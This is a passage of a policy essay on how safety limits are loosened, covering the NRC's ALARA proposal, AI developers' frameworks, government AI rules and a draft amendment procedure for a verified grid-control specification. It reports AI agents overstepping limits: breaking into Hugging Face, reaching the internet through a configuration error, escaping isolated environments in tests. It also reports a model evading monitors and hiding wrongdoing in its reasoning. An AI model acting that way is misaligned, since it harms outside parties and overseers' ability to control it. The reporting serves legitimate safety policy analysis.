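The agency rejected the scientific part of the criticism. In its proposal of 15 July 2026, the NRC kept the linear model because it found no accepted alternative ready for regulatory use. It also declined to name a safe dose. It cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that a threshold for cancer, if there is one, is no higher than 10 millisieverts (mSv). The proposal would keep the American limits of 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public, but would delete ALARA.

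The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that companies and inspectors had come to treat ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") as a demand to reduce every dose whenever possible, "without a reasonable stopping point". Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reported that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared this to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He said that dropping ALARA would particularly help the designers of small reactors.

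The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which employers must take more precautions as doses rise. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, point out that the examples given for workers below the limit are already required, namely training above 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. Companies could also justify their decisions by comparing a precaution's cost with a benchmark of $5,200 for each 10 mSv it spares one person. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that is about $10 million per fatal cancer prevented. The NRC found that companies generally spend well above this benchmark, which supports its complaint about waste.

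In 2021, however, the NRC refused petitions that made similar complaints and asked it to abolish ALARA. It explained that the rule required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description correct, but now argues that clarifying the rule would not change how people apply it. Its case for loosening therefore depends on evidence about compliance costs rather than a discovery that radiation is less harmful. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that radiation safety specialist Amir Bahadori found the proposal generally consistent with current science but noted that it omits key studies supporting the linear model.

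### What would change under unchanged limits

When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal, Nieh stressed that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". The main figures do stay the same, but the proposal loosens several of the rules around them:

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's dose in one year | 50 mSv, with burdensome exceptions | Up to 100 mSv, if the five-year total stays within 250 mSv |
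| Higher public limits on request | At most 5 mSv a year | No fixed ceiling |
| Constraint on radioactive releases | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.25 mSv a year |
| Unplanned dose above a worker's yearly limit | Company must report it | Company must report it only if the five-year total exceeds 250 mSv |

The NRC estimates that the change for releases would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 to 9 in 10,000.

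Deleting ALARA also weakens the old argument for the 50 mSv limit, which relied on typical workers' doses staying far below it. If companies stop trying to keep doses that low, more workers could receive doses at the limit, where the International Commission on Radiological Protection later judged the risk too high. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, expects companies to lose their incentive to maintain existing protections. In the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), he accuses the agency of allowing higher exposures to save the industry money.

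Doses would not necessarily rise, because companies could keep their current programmes, and many may prefer to. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, thinks ALARA was a fair idea that became too demanding and ambiguous. Nicole Martinez, a member of the international commission, favours the graded approach but told Nuclear News that the NRC should not extend yearly limits without considering lifetime exposure. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses.

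The expected savings are modest. The NRC estimates about $9.5 million a year for industry and $1 million for regulators. At the dollar value the NRC itself assigns to radiation exposure, a total of about 20 extra sieverts a year across everyone affected would cancel out the savings, for example if 20,000 people each received 1 mSv more. Bahadori called the savings "quite small" and suggested that workers might demand higher pay if they thought their risk had increased.

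### The state of the final rule

According to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order required final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The agency gave the public 45 days to comment on the radiation proposal. Four members of the House of Representatives asked for more time, but Nieh (2026) refused on 27 August, four days before comments closed. The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA from its own rules without a public rulemaking.

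The NRC nevertheless fell behind. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to finish on time. As of 1 September, they planned to publish the final radiation rule on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The rule's text may still change. The agency dropped two of its original proposals when it completed a separate rule on licensing hearings in November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

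### Tests for a sound loosening

A regulator should first ask whether the largest plausible remaining risk would be acceptable. The best estimate is not enough, because a small study can produce a reassuring estimate with a wide confidence interval. In RECORD, the upper end of the interval for heart attacks was a 59 per cent increase. If 100 in 10,000 patients would have a heart attack each year anyway, that increase would mean up to 59 more. Such a risk might be acceptable for a drug with no substitute, but hardly for one with a good alternative.

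Someone with no stake in the result should check the evidence. The Duke team independently checked the rosiglitazone evidence, although GlaxoSmithKline had to arrange the work. The NRC, by contrast, is reducing the role of independent advice. In November 2026, it published a rule that would end the power of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

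Loosening in steps limits the damage from a mistake. FedEx had only four of its MD-11s flying nearly two months after the grounding ended, so a flaw in the repair would at first have endangered few flights. If loosening the restrictions on rosiglitazone had proved a mistake, the FDA could have restored them within months. A reactor built with thinner shielding would be much harder to correct, because it may run for decades. The NRC could loosen the rules for existing plants first, because companies can reverse changes in working practices there. It could then wait for dose records before relaxing the design requirements for new plants.

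After a limit is loosened, monitoring has to be able to detect whether it was loosened too far. Counting cancers would not work for radioactive releases, because the increase would be too small to notice. If 10,000 people all received the new maximum, the NRC's figures imply about five more fatal cancers over 70 years, alongside roughly 2,000 other deaths from solid tumours. Measured doses would give a much earlier warning, and the NRC could commit to restoring a stricter rule if average doses rose by a stated amount. But its proposal would let companies note that a worker's dose was small without recording the dose itself, and researchers need those figures to learn whether small doses cause harm.

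## How AI developers and governments have changed their limits so far

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own safety limits and publish them in safety frameworks. These frameworks list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needs. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

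OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework therefore lets OpenAI tighten or loosen a limit without an outsider's consent.

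### Tightening before anyone has proved the danger

Developers cannot easily prove that a model has crossed a threshold. They can test whether it answers difficult questions about viruses, but they cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon with its help. Both companies have therefore tightened their safeguards once they could no longer rule out the danger.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The threshold for these safeguards was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added programs that block dangerous answers as the model writes them, and more than 100 security controls, many of them to prevent theft of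 the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no date for this.

About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its definition of Level 3 security to exclude some employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised the change. Anthropic may have met the old standard anyway, but a company that writes and applies its own limit can loosen it when it would otherwise fail to meet it.

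OpenAI took a similar precaution on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, as its models approached that threshold, OpenAI had described the safeguards it would need. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having High capability in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

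In all three cases the company released the model on the day it announced the classification, so the precaution changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, though preparing for it may have taken months. If the hazard had turned out not to be real, the company would have spent some extra money on security and annoyed users by blocking harmless questions. If it had missed a real hazard, the model could have helped somebody build a weapon.

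### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The next precaution was more disruptive, because it applied to development as well as release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

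OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

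On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later. This was consistent with its framework, which requires sufficient safeguards and does not forbid the capability.

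At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to extend that access to more defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

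The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a set designed to get round its training, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, so OpenAI also relied on separate programs to detect misuse. Another test gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, though the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests.

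A weakness in the monitoring is more troubling. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall, so these results do not show that it evades monitors in ordinary use, but the monitors are meant to catch departures from a model's ordinary behavior.

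The Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of AI capabilities, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest. But it objected that OpenAI created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and does the assessing itself. OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but it did not have to act on their results.

In early December, OpenAI agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses through a programming tool owned by SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI cited stronger terms of use and improvements to its own safeguards.

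### Two stops and restarts at OpenAI

OpenAI's first emergency stop followed an attack on an outside company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Astra was not involved. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI admitted that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

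OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the work task by task and let each task resume once it met the new requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.)

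OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for its training environment. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. This resembles the staged return of the MD-11, except that OpenAI both set the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

Despite the new requirements, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian agency report, attributed the pause instead to agents exceeding their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI disclosed those incidents on 25 September, a few hours before it announced the pause. But it later said that training had resumed on 1 October after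 11 days, so the pause would have begun on 20 September, which fits the internet incident better.

OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It cut its research models off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape from the new environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents got out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before restarting. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

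OpenAI published its explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, so outsiders had no chance to comment before training resumed. A day earlier, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

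OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that must give every research task permission before a model can produce any output. Staff or an automatic monitor can withdraw permission, and the model stops within 35 seconds. If the service fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe, for any research task in which a model acts as an agent. The service lets OpenAI halt a model much as an aircraft can be grounded, but it would not help with a stolen copy.

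OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI based the decision on tests rather than on harm to an outsider, so the limit worked as the framework intends.

### Anthropic's quieter pause

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during security tests. Axios reported that on 14 August the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic revealed two weeks later that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. It had also halted outside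 cybersecurity evaluations.

Both statements can be true, because a company can pause risky parts of its training without pausing a whole model. But people who read only the August statement could not have known that some training had stopped.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Before these incidents, Anthropic had loosened its own framework. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not provide the required safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

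Anthropic justified this by arguing that if careful developers stopped while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Chris Painter of METR warned in Time that without clear thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Other companies have similar exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework makes adoption of its safeguards depend partly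 on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

These clauses loosen a limit even though nobody has found the hazard to be smaller. The argument for them is that one company's restraint achieves little if a rival has already created the danger, but every company can make this argument at the same time. If five developers each relaxed their safeguards and added one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, each could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the total risk would rise by five points. OpenAI's promise to check the overall risk would help only if the check took into account how rivals were likely to respond.

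Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November. In September he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

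UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued while dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to make later models more capable. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

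The critics disagreed about what was wrong with the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or could check the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough. The article still accepted that some delay had occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in an October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

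In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland objected to the length, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he wants an early pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. They disagree largely about how long the safety research will take, and six weeks of research cannot settle that.

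### Who can change the public rules

Governments have begun to set limits that a developer cannot waive. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could base an emergency order on these powers, but restricting sales would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

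The rules differ greatly in how easily someone can change them:

| Rule | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety framework, under Californian law | The developer | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days of a material change |
| The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office, working with developers and outside experts | Review and adapt the code as standards develop |
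| The amount of computing that triggers the EU's strictest duties for models | The Commission | Adopt a legal act, which the European Parliament or the member states' Council can block within three months, or six if extended |
| The duties and deadlines in the EU AI Act itself | Parliament and the Council | Pass an amending law that the Commission has proposed |

The code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must keep their frameworks up to date and send each new version to the AI Office within five business days. The code can be revised for a new hazard faster than the Act can, but developers may show compliance in another way instead of signing it.

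Legislation is the slowest way to change limits, and it has already been used to loosen them. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards were late. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, according to National Law Review. Companies could reasonably complain that they did not know how to comply. Digital rights groups objected that people would go longer without protection from systems already in use.

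California's law, in force since January 2026, lets a large developer weaken its framework without anyone's approval, provided it publishes its reasons. The process resembles an American interim rule, except that the public isn't invited to comment. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That makes published commitments more credible but also gives companies a reason to make fewer firm commitments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a framework and explain material changes.

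There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord.

One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

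Amodei wants Congress to go further and let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. He argues that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. He did not propose figures for the capability thresholds, which he would leave to an expert agency.

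### What aviation separates and AI developers combine

In aviation, a regulator issues the order and approves the repair, but with Astra, OpenAI did everything itself, from finding the hazard to deciding that the safeguards were good enough for release. In the July incident, however, an outside company, Hugging Face, raised the alarm because it was the victim.

This arrangement lets developers act quickly. OpenAI restricted Astra the day after concluding that it might be Critical, and its engineers knew the model better than any regulator could have. But Boeing also knew the MD-11 better than anyone and still misjudged its bearing failures. A developer's incentive to be cautious is weakest at the end of a pause, when every further week costs it money and it produces the evidence for restarting.

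The FAA's order also grounded every American operator's MD-11s on the same day, so UPS could not gain by flying while FedEx waited. OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI, so its rivals could keep training.

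## Writing an amendment procedure for a verified AI specification

OpenAI and Anthropic could restart their own work when they judged it safe, because nobody else controlled the limits. Parties who share a specification backed by a proof need an amendment procedure, which will be easier to write before they disagree.

In an invented example, 30,000 copies of one AI agent each control some equipment in a regional power grid, such as a substation or a large battery. The grid's operators, a regulator and consumer bodies have agreed on a safety specification, S, which forbids the agents from overloading a line or cutting power to a hospital. A verifier has checked the agents against a world model of the grid and accepted a certificate that they satisfy S. An agent then opens and closes a circuit breaker 40 times in an hour to save money, and the breaker overheats and sets fire to a building.

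### Finding out which part is wrong

The fault could lie in the specification, the world model or the verifier. Investigators can replay the record of the incident and compare it with the model and with S:

- If the breaker did something that the world model rules out, the model is false. It may assume, for example, that breakers cool within seconds.
- If the model allows for everything that happened and S does not forbid it, the specification omits a harm. Nobody wrote a rule against burning out breakers.
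- If the model allows for it and S does forbid it, the verifier accepted a bad proof, or the agents are running different software from the version it checked.

The last case is harder to judge when the certificate only bounds the probability of a violation, because a single violation could be bad luck. But if the bound was one in a million a year, an error is more likely, unless the parties had been almost certain that the proof was correct.

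To repair an omission, the parties add a condition, such as "no breaker may switch more than six times in an hour". Someone must then translate the condition into a formal language. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which tested two language models on 303 logic problems, warns that a formal system can guarantee a proof but not a faithful translation. The parties could test the translation as *MutDafny* (2025) does, by deliberately adding small errors to a program to expose weaknesses in its specification. If the verifier still accepts an agent altered to switch a breaker seven times in an hour, the formal version of the condition is too weak.

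If the world model is false, the parties have to correct it and verify everything that relied on it again. Adding C would not be enough, because a proof of C in a false model is no more reliable than the old proof of S. An old certificate remains valid only if the corrected model allows no behaviour that the old one excluded, and accounting for a newly discovered hazard usually means allowing some.

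If the verifier made the error, S and the world model can stay unchanged, but the parties have to recheck every certificate it accepted. Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematical proofs, had such an error. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug three days later and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lean (2026) noted at the time.

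Two independent checkers are safer than one because a bug in one will often show up as a disagreement with the other. An outside checker called nanoda did not have the bug that Kumar exploited. But according to Lean's release notes, a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate bug in nanoda. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against an AI system that searches for bugs in both.

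Past experience suggests looking first at the specification and at whatever the proof left out. *MutDafny* reports that Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes their finding that the faults were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the code connecting verified parts to the rest. Fonseca's team found none in the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of searching. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports the same pattern for CompCert, which translates C code into machine instructions.

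Verifiers for neural networks have a worse record. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to contain 206 hidden violations of the properties a verifier would check. The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. The grid's agents would probably contain neural networks, so the parties should not rule out a verifier error too quickly.

### Why tightening leaves a gap in the proof

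Suppose the investigators find that the specification, S, omitted a harm, and the parties add a clause, C, to cover it. The new specification is "S and C". The old certificate proves that the agents satisfy S, but C does not follow from S. (If it did, S would already have forbidden the 40 switches.) As soon as the parties adopt C, there is no proof that the agents meet the specification in force, even though the agents have not changed.

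The new certificate takes less work if the agents already satisfy C, because the verifier only has to prove C and add that to the proof of S. ARIA is funding tools that would check such additions without rechecking everything else. But if the developer has to retrain the agents to satisfy C, the old proof no longer applies to them, and the verifier has to prove S again too.

Probability bounds also add up. If one certificate limits the yearly chance of violating S to 1 in 10,000, and another does the same for C, the yearly chance of violating either is at most 2 in 10,000. Parties that want to keep the old total limit need a stronger proof of at least one condition.

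A proof can fail even if the agents are safe. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) lists seven possible reasons for failure, including a bug in the specification, a bug in the prover, and a prover too weak to find a proof that exists. The conditions may also conflict. If a seventh switch is the only way to keep a hospital supplied, no agent can satisfy both S and C, and the parties have to decide which rule takes priority. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked "rulebook" for self-driving cars.

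Loosening a specification, unlike tightening it, requires no new proof, because an agent that satisfies "S and C" also satisfies S alone. The parties can delete C with no technical obstacle to slow them down, so any safeguard against hasty deletion has to be in the voting rules.

### What the agents do in the meantime

Until the verifier accepts a new certificate, the parties can stop the agents, put them into a fallback mode, block dangerous actions at run time, or let the agents carry on for a limited time.

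Stopping the agents prevents further mistakes by them, but somebody still has to balance supply and demand every second. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point with the example of a self-driving car, whose controller should not simply be disabled while the car is moving. A control room that has relied on 30,000 agents for years may not have enough trained staff to replace them.

A fallback mode keeps the grid running with fewer abilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends an established design called Simplex, in which a monitor can transfer control from a capable but unproven controller to a simpler, verified one. Engineers can't prove in advance that the simple controller meets a condition nobody has thought of, but its simplicity can make the proof quick once the condition is known. For example, if the controller can only open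 each breaker once to isolate a fault, engineers can quickly prove that it never switches a breaker seven times in an hour. The fallback's proof should also rely on weaker assumptions than the main proof, so that it can still hold despite some errors in the world model.

Blocking lets the agents keep most of their abilities. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a "shield" that simulates each action an AI controller proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. In the paper's simulations, learned controllers without this structure were brittle under stress, while methods concerned only with safety were too cautious. To enforce C, the shield would only need to count how often each breaker had switched.

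However, blocking the seventh switch might leave a line overloaded, which S forbids. The old certificate assumed that the agents' commands would take effect, so the verifier has to check the agents and the shield together. Blocking is also less useful if the world model is wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the equipment, but detects an error in the model only from physical effects that have already begun. A shield that relies on simulation may also repeat the model's error.

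### A risk budget for carrying on

If the parties let the agents keep operating, they need to decide for how long. Let *N* be the number of agents, *r* the rate of serious harms per agent-hour, and *B* the total probability of serious harm that the parties will accept before the repair. If the agents fail independently and *B* is small, the time allowed is about *B*/(*N* × *r*). This resembles EASA's reaction time for aircraft defects, with one budget for the whole fleet.

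With 30,000 agents, a rate of 1 in 100 million and an accepted probability of 0.01, the agents may run for 0.01 ÷ (30,000 × 0.00000001), or about 33 hours. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Serious harms per agent-hour | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 33 hours |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 4½ months |

The parties would struggle to choose between these rows. Suppose the agents had already run for 14 months, or about 300 million agent-hours, before the fire. With only one fire in that time, the usual 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 12 billion agent-hours to 1 in 54 million. The time allowed could therefore be anywhere from 18 hours to more than five months.

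If all three rates in the table were equally likely, the parties should allow only about one hour. As with aircraft defects, choosing the middle row as a compromise would therefore be unsafe. The parties could allow more time by running fewer agents. With 3,000 in normal operation and the rest in fallback mode, the 33 hours would become 333.

The parties also have to decide how often they can accept such a risk. If they accepted a 0.01 probability of serious harm from each of ten hazards, the chance of at least one serious harm would be nearly 10 per cent.

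### A draft procedure

The numbers in these clauses are illustrative, and parties to a real agreement would negotiate their own.

1. **Trigger.** Any party may order the agents into fallback mode for up to 72 hours, but may not repeat the order on the same evidence. A longer order needs the support of a party from another group. An EU member state can similarly suspend a drug on its own territory before the others agree. The power should not belong only to whoever knows the equipment best, because Boeing knew of the MD-11's bearing failures and judged them harmless.

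2. **Written finding.** By the next working day, the party must publish its evidence and its own engineers' advice, and state whether it suspects the specification, the world model or the verifier. It need not know the cause, just as the FAA did not when it grounded the MD-11. Publishing the engineers' advice would expose the kind of internal disagreement that the CDC's border order concealed.

3. **Scope.** An emergency order may forbid more than S does but may not permit anything that S forbids. This prevents parties from using it to loosen a limit, as EPA used good cause to postpone limits for steel mills. The order must also name the software versions and equipment it covers, as EASA's A320 order named the suspect computer.

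4. **Interim default.** If the parties cannot agree on what to do, the agents stay in fallback mode. They may carry on normally only within a risk budget calculated from the highest plausible rate. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash on an estimate that probably assumed too much of its pilots.

5. **Expiry.** An order lasts at most 60 days, and renewing it requires new evidence. If the parties have not voted by then, the order continues for up to 14 days while an independent panel decides whether C becomes an interim limit. The panel prevents a lapse like that of OSHA's COVID-19 standard for healthcare workers, and the deadline prevents an order without an end date, like the CDC's.

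6. **Ratification.** The parties take comments, answer them and vote on C within the 60 days, because American agencies never followed 64 of 116 interim rules with a final one. Two of the three groups can tighten S, but loosening it takes all three. That makes a mistaken condition hard to remove, so C needs a review date. Saccharin's warning label lasted 23 years.

7. **Exit condition.** Normal operation resumes when two independent verifiers accept a certificate for "S and C", or when the panel finds that the hazard does not exist. A few hundred agents return first, much as FedEx brought back its MD-11s gradually. The order must name who will pay for the work. Europe's suspension of rosiglitazone never ended, partly because the manufacturer had little reason to fund the necessary research.

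8. **Remedy.** If the alarm was false, a fund to which all parties contribute pays the proven costs of the order. A party that acted in good faith owes no penalty, but one that concealed evidence must repay the fund. The panel rules on complaints even after an order has ended. Otherwise the harmed party could go uncompensated, like exporters who win a WTO case.

These clauses favour tightening, which is reasonable only if the fallback mode is safe and not too expensive. If the fallback mode caused regular power cuts, a 72-hour order could do more damage than the hazard, and the parties might want to require a second signature from the start.

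The procedure combines several safeguards that emergency powers need elsewhere to prevent abuse. It also requires evidence, further research and review, much as Article 5.7 does for provisional food bans.

### Where the older cases are a poor guide

Copies of one AI model may all respond in the same wrong way to the same unusual signal, unlike MD-11s, which shared a design but had parts that cracked at different rates. Suppose one signal would make all 30,000 agents fail together, and the probability of it arriving is 1 in 100 million each hour. The failure rate per agent is the same as before, but the chance of any harm is 30,000 times smaller than if the agents failed independently. Under a budget based only on that chance, the agents could run for a million hours, or 114 years, even though a single failure could black out the region. The parties therefore need a separate, much stricter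 limit on the probability of a very large event.

Aviation also has better data. Airlines record flight hours and failures over decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the old model's record is weaker evidence about the new one.

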